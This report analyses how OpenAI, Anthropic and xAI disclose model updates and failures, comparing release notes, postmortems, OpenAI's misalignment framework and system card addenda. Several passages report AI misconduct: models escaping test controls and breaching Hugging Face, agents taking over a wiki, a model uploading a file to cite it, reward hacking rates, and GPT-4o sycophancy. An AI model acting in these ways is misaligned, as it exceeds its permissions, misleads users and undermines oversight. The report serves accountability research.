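OpenAI had given a reason for vague release notes well before the sycophancy episode. Its 12 August 2024 entry on GPT-4o began with "Bug fixes and performance improvements" in quotation marks, apparently as a joke about the stock phrase in app updates. OpenAI had found that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version, but it could not explain exactly how the answers differed. It wrote that measuring and communicating such changes in detail was "an ongoing area of research in itself".

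In ordinary software, programmers edit particular lines of code and can list the functions they have changed. Post-training adjusts weights that the model uses for every kind of answer, so an update meant to improve one trait can alter others that nobody was checking. Averages can also hide changes, since an update that makes answers about cooking shorter and answers about medicine longer may leave the average length the same. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

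But a developer can publish what it measured without describing everything that changed. OpenAI must have compared the two versions in August 2024 to know that users preferred the new one, so it could have reported how often they did. Less than six months later, when it launched o3-mini, it reported that expert evaluators preferred the new model's answers to o1-mini's 56% of the time. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a new dictation model had a word error rate at least 10% lower than the previous model's in the top languages it tested. DeepSeek also published before-and-after scores for some updates to deepseek-chat.

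Even style is often countable. Suppose OpenAI had tested its March 2026 update by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 prompts, and had found teasers in 300 of the old answers and 120 of the new ones. (These numbers are invented.) The 95% margin of error for each rate is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. The result would be a fall from 30% to 12%, with margins of about three and two percentage points. OpenAI could have fitted that into one sentence of the release note. Readers would have learned how common the habit had been and how much of it remained.

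Publishing every offline test result would probably not have prevented the release of OpenAI's April 2025 update, because none of the tests covered sycophancy. But it would have shown outsiders which behaviours OpenAI was testing, and someone might have asked about sycophancy. A company could also publish only the results that make an update look good, though this would be harder if it reported the same set of tests every time.

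OpenAI's notes have become less informative on this point since it made its promise. In January 2025, OpenAI named five benchmarks on which an update to GPT-4o had improved, though without scores, and mentioned that the model would use more emoji. It did not name a benchmark for any of the nine updates in the table.

### The o4-mini rollback of June 2025

On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced in one sentence that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot because its automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. OpenAI did not define content flags, which are probably automatic warnings that a message or answer may break its rules.

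The monitoring seems to have worked, since software detected the problem within days, whereas in April it was users who reported one. The case also supports OpenAI's argument that the effects of an update are hard to predict, because a change to answer length had apparently affected something else.

The disclosure of this update was much weaker. The original deployment has no entry in either list of release notes or in the API changelog. Users could first read about the update when OpenAI announced the rollback, about five weeks after the company had promised to announce even subtle changes. The ChatGPT release notes do not mention the rollback either.

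OpenAI also left out the size of the increase, the kind of content involved and the name of the snapshot, so readers cannot tell how serious the problem was. The new version might have become more willing to produce harmful content, or it might only have written longer answers, which gave the monitoring tools more text to flag.

### The thinking-time mistake of early 2026

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI lets paying users choose how long ChatGPT does this. When OpenAI introduced the choice in September 2025, Plus and Business subscribers could choose between Standard (the new default) and Extended (for harder questions). Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy.

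In an entry of 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed three changes to these settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking:

- On 10 January it lowered Standard and Light because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also lowered Extended by mistake.
- On 3 February it made another small reduction to Standard, "based on testing".
- On 4 February it returned Extended to its earlier level.

OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting the error and dating each step. But for 25 days, people who had asked for more reasoning received less than before, and neither list of release notes mentioned it. OpenAI took just as long to announce its deliberate reduction to Standard, which it did not reverse. Both changes were silent updates in Abraham and Bucknall's sense until 4 February. A user who noticed worse answers in January and checked the release notes would have found only one change to GPT-5.2, and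 it concerned the personality of Instant, a different model.

OpenAI gave no figures for the old and new thinking times, so users could not judge how much reasoning they had lost. It also did not say how the mistake happened or whether it had made answers less accurate. It said the original change was based on user preference, the same kind of evidence that had misled it in April 2025. Such evidence can mislead because people notice a faster answer at once but may miss an extra error in it.

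The API changelog shows how OpenAI could have been clearer about the change to ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced there in February that GPT-5.2 was 40% faster, it said that the model was the same. In ChatGPT, OpenAI had made answers faster by reducing the reasoning behind them, which, unlike the API change, is likely to make them worse.

OpenAI said it would keep adjusting thinking times and would give users "clear controls when there are meaningful tradeoffs", but it did not promise to announce each adjustment. The controls are of limited use if OpenAI can change what "Extended" means without notice.

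### System prompts and the Model Spec

Published system prompts partly make up for vague release notes. OpenAI's argument from 2024 is weakest for these prompts, because they are text and a company can show exactly which words it changed. OpenAI announced changes to system prompts in May 2025 and January 2026 but did not print the old or new wording in either entry. Anthropic publishes the core prompt for its Claude apps, so readers can compare versions if they have saved earlier ones.

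A published prompt is only one part of the product. Anthropic could retrain a model or adjust a safety classifier without changing the prompt. Readers also cannot reliably predict the effect of new wording. The accuracy prompt in the *FIGS* study, for example, had a side effect that only a test could have revealed.

The other substitute is the changelog of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI summarised four revisions in its release notes between September 2025 and August 2026, and some of these summaries are far more detailed than its notes on models. In September 2025 it added a top level, called Root, above system prompt instructions, for rules that nobody can override in a conversation. In October it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance or isolation. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to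 17. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false premises, a subject closely related to sycophancy.

These entries describe what OpenAI wants its models to do. They do not show which models OpenAI has trained to follow a revision or how often those models follow it. OpenAI released the sycophantic April 2025 update even though the Model Spec already advised against sycophancy.

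Revision dates are also an unreliable guide to when a model's behaviour changed. OpenAI began rolling out its update to GPT-5 Instant's handling of distress on 3 October 2025, but it announced the related guidance on delusions and mania on 27 October. Someone using the Model Spec's changelog to date the change in ChatGPT would have placed it more than three weeks too late.

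## Postmortems by Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its thinking-time mistake in a single release note. A developer may publish a full postmortem after a failure that draws more complaints. Anthropic published postmortems in September 2025 and April 2026, after users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Elon Musk's company xAI published two shorter ones in 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted racially charged and then antisemitic messages on the social network X.

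### What a useful postmortem contains

People who relied on a faulty model want to know which of their work to check and whether the fault is likely to return. A postmortem helps them most if it includes:

- a timeline, with the dates on which the fault began and ended for each model and platform;
- the share of users and requests that the fault affected;
- the cause, in enough detail for other developers to look for the same fault;
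- the reason testing missed it;
- how the company found it, because if users noticed first, the company's monitoring failed too;
- remedies that outsiders can check.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what to put in an incident report and what records developers should keep and give to investigators on request. A postmortem contains only what the company decides to report, and readers who cannot see the records have to take most of it on trust.

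### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become frequent and persistent. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), in which it blamed three faults in the software that runs its models:

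- A router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally made models produce text that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- New code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in a compiler (software that translates programs for a chip), and the bug sometimes ruled out the most likely word.

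All three were system-layer faults. The weights stayed the same, so locking in a dated snapshot gave developers no protection.

Anthropic gave unusually exact figures for the routing fault. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which accidentally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The fault was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's service.

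The share of users was so much higher than the usual share of requests because people send many requests. If each request has an independent chance p of going to the wrong server, a user's chance of meeting the fault at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance reaches 30% after about 45 requests if p is 0.8%, and after about two if p is 16%. The chances were not actually independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", and a server that had wrongly received one message was likely to receive the follow-ups as well. The 30% therefore includes people who had anything from one poor answer to a whole session of them.

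These figures made the problem look larger than Anthropic's earlier notices had. Anthropic reported on its status page, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that a fix had resolved it. According to the postmortem, that fix did not finish reaching Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. In a 12 September update to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models. The notices were still useful, since customers learned from them that something had been wrong, at least eight days before the full explanation appeared.

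In its postmortem, Anthropic did not say what share of users or requests the stray text or the compiler bug affected. It also dated the code change behind the compiler bug to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another.

Anthropic was more candid about its testing. Before releasing a change to everyone, the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small "canary" group. These checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still score well on a benchmark while making more of them. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers. Anthropic concluded that it had "relied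 too heavily on noisy evaluations".

Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters. Outsiders cannot check any of this directly because Anthropic did not commit to publishing the results, though the next round of complaints provided some indirect evidence.

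### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints, mostly about Claude Code. By 14 April the complaints had reached the news, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the anger over Claude's performance. Anthropic had by then reversed two of the three changes responsible, and it introduced the third on 16 April.

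It explained all three on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

**Reasoning effort.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced slightly less intelligent answers on most tasks but did so much faster. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

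On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and use tools strangely. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

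On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in a final answer. The instruction made Claude worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The change in reasoning effort resembles OpenAI's reduction of ChatGPT's thinking time two months earlier, but Anthropic disclosed its change better. It told users about the new default in a message inside the product and let them switch back, whereas OpenAI told nobody about its change for 25 days. Anthropic's notice still did not prevent the complaints. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, and many may never have connected the message with the poorer answers that followed.

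Anthropic did not say what share of users any of the three changes affected, although it had published such figures for the routing fault in 2025. It said much more about why its tests had missed the problems. The lost-reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

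Several weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the short-answer instruction. Anthropic found the harm later by running more evaluations and removing lines of the prompt one at a time (ablation). On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction.

A fall of that size is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude solves 70% of coding tasks under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. With 500 tasks for each prompt, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is

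√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500 + 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the fall itself. By the formula given earlier for A/B tests, a company would need about 3,750 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if it ran both prompts on the same tasks and compared them one by one. A company that runs many evaluations will also see a few falls by chance, but a fall for two models on the same evaluation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, so readers cannot judge how strong its evidence was.

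InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) emphasised that the changes reached different groups of users at different times, which made the symptoms look unrelated. The 2025 faults had confused Anthropic in much the same way. Comparing the two episodes gives some indication of how well Anthropic kept its earlier promises. Its monitoring of the API and the servers behind it had probably improved, since it could immediately rule out a fault there in 2026 but had needed weeks to find one in 2025. But it again struggled to separate real complaints from ordinary variation, and again credited users with helping it find the faults.

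Anthropic also made two statements that are hard to test. In 2025 it said it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. In 2026 it said it never intentionally degrades its models. The second is true only if "models" means the weights, because Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. Users could not have told whether they had a worse model or the same model thinking less.

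Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also promised to release changes more gradually if they might make Claude less intelligent, and to have more employees use the same version as the public. The only promise outsiders can check is that Anthropic would explain product decisions through a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and in threads on the code-sharing site GitHub.

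### xAI's statement of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI posted an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

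xAI gave a precise start time and a partial cause. It did not say who made the change, what the new wording was, how long it stayed in place or how many replies it affected. It also did not say how it found the problem, though users were posting screenshots of the replies. Grok's replies to users included the claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's account of its own company is poor evidence, and xAI's statement did not use the phrase.

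xAI had given a similar explanation only three months before. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, Grok had briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The promise to publish prompts was the most useful to outsiders because they could check whether xAI kept it. Two months later, they found that xAI had not fully done so.

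### xAI's apology of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that supplies instructions to Grok's account on X. The update brought back some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July. It said it had removed the old code and reorganised the system to prevent further abuse, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

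xAI explained the cause far better than it had in May. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the company described running ablations on the prompt and finding three harmful lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together they led Grok to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. Any developer with a bot that answers public posts could learn from this, because the second and third instructions look harmless.

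But Willison searched the GitHub history of the prompts that xAI published and found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in them. Two days before the apology, he had used the published prompts, as xAI intended, to work out what had gone wrong, and the omission had led him to guess that the cause was a different instruction, about politically incorrect claims. He concluded that xAI was updating the published prompts by hand and recommended that it automate the process.

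xAI and its owner also disagreed about the cause. The company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. On the day of the apology, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, in a post that Maginative reproduced. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, doubted that a change of prompt could push other companies' models so far. Perhaps the prompt triggered behaviour that the weights made possible. xAI could have tested this by giving the same prompt to another model, but it reported no such test.

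In the passages that Engadget and Willison quoted, xAI did not explain why it failed to catch the fault before release or say how many posts were affected. The timing also raises doubts about the monitoring team xAI promised in May. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot, so the bot stayed online until about 3 p.m., at least three hours after xAI noticed the problem.

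Within days, xAI gave a better example of the openness it had promised. On 15 July it announced that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model had been searching the web and finding the "MechaHitler" meme. It also said that when users asked for Grok 4's opinion, the model had been looking up what Musk thought. xAI changed the prompts and published the edits on GitHub, where Willison could quote the new lines.

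There is less evidence on whether xAI kept publishing its prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI was still regularly publishing the prompts for its Grok products, while Google and Meta did not publish theirs. But in April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products, and by the end of May SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated listing, showed no change to the repository for six months. xAI may have stopped publishing its prompts, or the prompts may not have changed, though six months would be a long time without a change.

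Grok had also produced new racist posts, which X was investigating in March 2026, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary. Nothing in the entry suggests that a prompt change was responsible this time, but the new posts weaken xAI's description of the July episode as an isolated incident.

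### How the postmortems compare

The table adds OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update. It counts calendar days from the start of the earliest fault to publication.

| Postmortem | First fault to publication | Share affected | Cause | Why testing missed it | Who noticed | Remedies outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 24 April to 2 May 2025: 8 days | Not given | Several training changes together; an early assessment | No launch test for sycophancy; testers' doubts overruled | Users and staff | Whether OpenAI announces updates and explains their limitations |
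| xAI, South Africa | 14 to 15 May 2025: 1 day | Not given | Unauthorised prompt change; wording withheld | Someone bypassed review | Not stated | Published prompts |
| xAI, antisemitic posts | 7 to 12 July 2025: 5 days | Not given | Old instructions returned; three lines quoted | Not explained | xAI, the next morning | Published prompts |
| Anthropic, three faults | 5 August to 17 September 2025: 43 days | Given for the routing fault only | Detailed for all three | Noisy evaluations; limited access to conversations | Users | None |
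| Anthropic, Claude Code | 4 March to 23 April 2026: 50 days | Not given | Detailed for all three | Rare conditions; too few evaluations | Users | Explanations on X and GitHub |

xAI was fastest and explained least, while Anthropic took six or seven weeks and explained most. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the faults differed in difficulty. Thousands of people can see a bot praising Hitler, but a router that mishandles one request in 125 is hard to spot. The starting point also matters. If the count for Claude Code began with the lost-reasoning bug and not the change in default effort, it would fall from 50 days to 28.

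A company can publish a brief notice quickly and a detailed account later. Anthropic posted brief status notices in September 2025 before it had finished investigating, and OpenAI published a short account of the GPT-4o failure three days before the long one. The risk is that an early notice will be wrong, as when Anthropic reported that the routing fault was resolved.

### Who investigates, and how soon

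In all five cases the company investigated itself and decided what to publish. OpenAI involved outsiders after a different kind of failure, which concerned models in testing rather than a product update.

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped controls that should have kept them off the internet. The models then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced the breach on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released their own analysis the same day. Their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report was 37, according to Fortune (2026).

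OpenAI asked for the outside analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the first signs of trouble to more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The outside researchers could study the attack in depth, but their assignment did not include the earlier weeks in which OpenAI might have prevented it. For that period, readers depend on OpenAI's own account, which acknowledges the missed warnings.

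OpenAI was much less open about what it calls the "wiki incident". On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken over the wiki. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the day after the report that it had not disclosed the episode.

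OpenAI's delay seems to have been a choice. Fortune writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but that denial does not cover executives. It did not say when it had learned of the incident, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it waited. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. This argument has some merit, since The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident did not fit neatly into the European Union's reporting categories, but OpenAI did not need a standard to publish what it knew.

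### OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026

OpenAI published its own standard on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the target times:

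| Track | When OpenAI aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed time |

OpenAI placed the Hugging Face breach in the track with no fixed time, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That is reasonable for a case that involves another company's security, but it leaves the most serious incidents without a deadline. OpenAI's own staff also choose the track. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes who receives reports and how the duty to report is enforced among its design questions. Employees can flag a case to OpenAI, but because the framework is voluntary, no outside body can make the company publish it.

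Even so, the deadlines are far shorter than OpenAI's past delays. It released six reports with the framework, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the cases to October 2025, about 11 months earlier. In that case, a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases or had put them in the system card for a new model. Under the new framework, each report is to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

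The framework could cover some faulty updates to models already in use. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it applies from development through deployment and that a case can qualify without causing harm. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would arguably have qualified, because the model's sycophancy went against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI would not have had to disclose the problem much sooner, since its second account appeared six business days after the rollout began.

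Most of the other faults would fall outside the framework or be hard to classify. When a router sends a request to the wrong server, or a company reduces a model's thinking time by mistake, the model has not departed from its instructions. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 is a borderline case, since the bot followed its prompt but the prompt broke xAI's rules. OpenAI's first six reports all concern training or evaluation, and the examples OpenAI emphasises are unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved cooperation between AI systems. If OpenAI repeated its thinking-time mistake today, the framework would probably not require it to tell users any sooner.

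## When an update gets a system card addendum

Before releasing an update, a company decides how much of the original safety testing to repeat and whether to publish the results, often as an addendum to the system card. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules on when a model needs new testing or analysis. These rules concern catastrophic risks, so for most other changes the company decides, subject to any legal duties.

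### The companies' rules on retesting

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring three capabilities "during each covered deployment": helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release, and if it reaches "Critical", during development as well. A group of senior staff reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

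OpenAI expected frequent updates when it wrote this version. It said advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it was releasing models more often. It wanted tests it could run at that pace, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests were reliable.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical thresholds in November, when it published the card for GPT-6.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, quoted the card at length.

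The thresholds are very high. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sycophancy is not in any of the three categories, so the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have been far more sycophantic without coming near a threshold. The same is true of changes to a model's tone or thinking time.

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full set of evaluations if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It met that description in either of two cases:

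- automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the "effective compute";
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both makes it nine times as large. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit for evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that more time would prevent rushed work.

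The choice of baseline matters when a company makes many small updates. Suppose a full evaluation is required at four times the baseline's effective compute, and each update is equivalent to a 1.8-fold increase over the previous version. No update reaches the threshold when compared with its predecessor. But compared with the last fully tested model, the second update is at 3.2 times and the third is at 5.8, so the third requires a full evaluation.

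Anthropic has since replaced this rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose catastrophic risks it has already publicly analysed. The clause sets no numerical threshold, so Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies.

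The new baseline is also easier to move, because a public analysis can appear in a system card or "other public artifact", and a short addendum might count. In the example above, Anthropic could publish a brief analysis with each update, so that no update would ever be far ahead of the last one analysed.

The regular Risk Reports are a safeguard against that because they also cover small updates, though Anthropic expects to discuss similar models together. But a report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. If a model is released just after the cut-off, it could be about seven months before a report covers it.

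### What Anthropic retested for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, three months after Claude Opus 4. It decided that its policy required no further testing because the new model met neither condition for a full evaluation. It ran many tests anyway and published the results on release in its *System Card Addendum* (2025), a 22-page supplement to the Claude 4 card.

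The table gives a selection of the results.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to requests that break Anthropic's rules | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Creative biology questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task (score from 0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
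| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Best speed-up in a program-optimisation task | 72.65× | 58.47× |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks despite instructions not to | 19% | 18% |

Most of the differences are small, and a few, such as solving two more of the 35 cybersecurity challenges, could easily be chance. The share of harmful answers to forbidden requests fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%, though Anthropic called this a slight improvement.

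Anthropic also warned that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to reward hack in real use. Reward hacking, or "cheating", means satisfying the letter of a task without doing what the user wanted, for example by writing code that just prints the expected answer. OpenAI's release notes rarely contain such a warning.

The software result shows that an "incremental" update can use up much of a safety margin. Anthropic's threshold on that test was 50%, or 21 of the 42 problems. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of it and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so the update closed about two-fifths of the gap. Two more gains of that size would have crossed the threshold. This was only one of several tests of the model's ability to work independently, and Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on some of the others.

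To look for changes in character, Anthropic used an auditing program based on Opus 4 to hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, built on 290 mostly extreme scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. Anthropic found no other large change, but an auditor based on the previous version might miss faults that it shares with the new one.

The addendum contains less evidence on other subjects. For child safety, political bias, malicious coding and two tests of a model operating a computer, Anthropic wrote only that the results were similar or comparable to those for Opus 4. Readers can look up any Opus 4 figures in the original card, but the addendum gives none for Opus 4.1. It also gives no figures for sycophancy. Three months after OpenAI's rollback, Anthropic wrote that its measurements did not capture sycophancy directly, but that the behavior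 "appears to be present to a similar degree" in both versions.

Anthropic left out the slowest and most expensive work. It ran no trials of whether the model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, no sessions with expert red-teamers, and no new tests with government partners before release. It skipped one of its two sets of AI research tests and a survey of how its staff used the model. It tested single answers to forbidden and harmless requests only in English.

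Anthropic relied on outside assessments of Opus 4, which it said "remain relevant". That is reasonable if the two models are as similar as the automated tests suggest. But expert red-teamers find problems that automated tests miss, so good automated results are weak evidence that the experts would have found nothing new.

### The GPT-5 Instant update for people in distress

OpenAI took longer to publish its evidence for an update with more obvious risks. It announced in a release note on 3 October 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast model, to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress. With guidance from mental health experts, it had taught the model to calm such conversations and refer people to crisis services when appropriate.

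OpenAI changed the routing at the same time. Its router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to slower reasoning models. It would now send them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's stated reason was that Instant now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these questions and could answer faster.

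The addendum on sensitive conversations followed later that month, so readers waited up to 28 days for test results. OpenAI must already have had some results by 3 October to compare Instant with Thinking. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published an addendum on the day of release.

The addendum also omitted the comparison with GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI had relied on in the note. It compared the new version with the August default model instead. That comparison helps show the effect of the training, but it does not establish whether the new routing was safe.

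Suppose, with invented numbers, that the August model gave acceptable answers to people in distress 60% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 92% and the new Instant 88%. A comparison of the two default models would show a gain of 28 percentage points. But people whose messages had gone to GPT-5 Thinking would now get acceptable answers slightly less often. To judge the whole update, readers need scores for all three models and an estimate of how many distressed users the router had been sending to the reasoning models.

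### Pointers and pages of scores

A company can also refer readers to an existing document. In its release note for o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card, explaining that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3".

But o3-pro spends longer reasoning than o3, and OpenAI said in the same note that this made it better. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category, and it scored higher than o3 on academic tests. OpenAI also used a stricter test, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly all four times. If the attempts are independent, raising the success rate per attempt from 80% to 90% raises the chance of passing from 41% to 66%.

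The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous task with four difficult steps. A model that is somewhat more reliable at each step may be much more likely to complete the whole task. Results for o3 could therefore understate what o3-pro can do, even though the two models have the same weights. Those results are better evidence about traits that depend mostly on training, such as which requests the model refuses, although longer reasoning could affect those too.

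A standing page of scores, such as the Safety Evaluations Hub that OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1, suits frequent updates because the company can add a row of results without writing a new report. The page is useful as a record only if each row names a dated snapshot and the old rows remain. If a company replaces an old score with a new one, readers can no longer see whether the model got better or worse. Readers may also assume an old score applies to the version they are using if the company changes the model without updating the page.

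OpenAI now publishes system cards on another website, its Deployment Safety Hub. A card on a web page is easy to update, but just as easy to alter without readers noticing. Mowshowitz spotted that OpenAI had softened a passage about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day.

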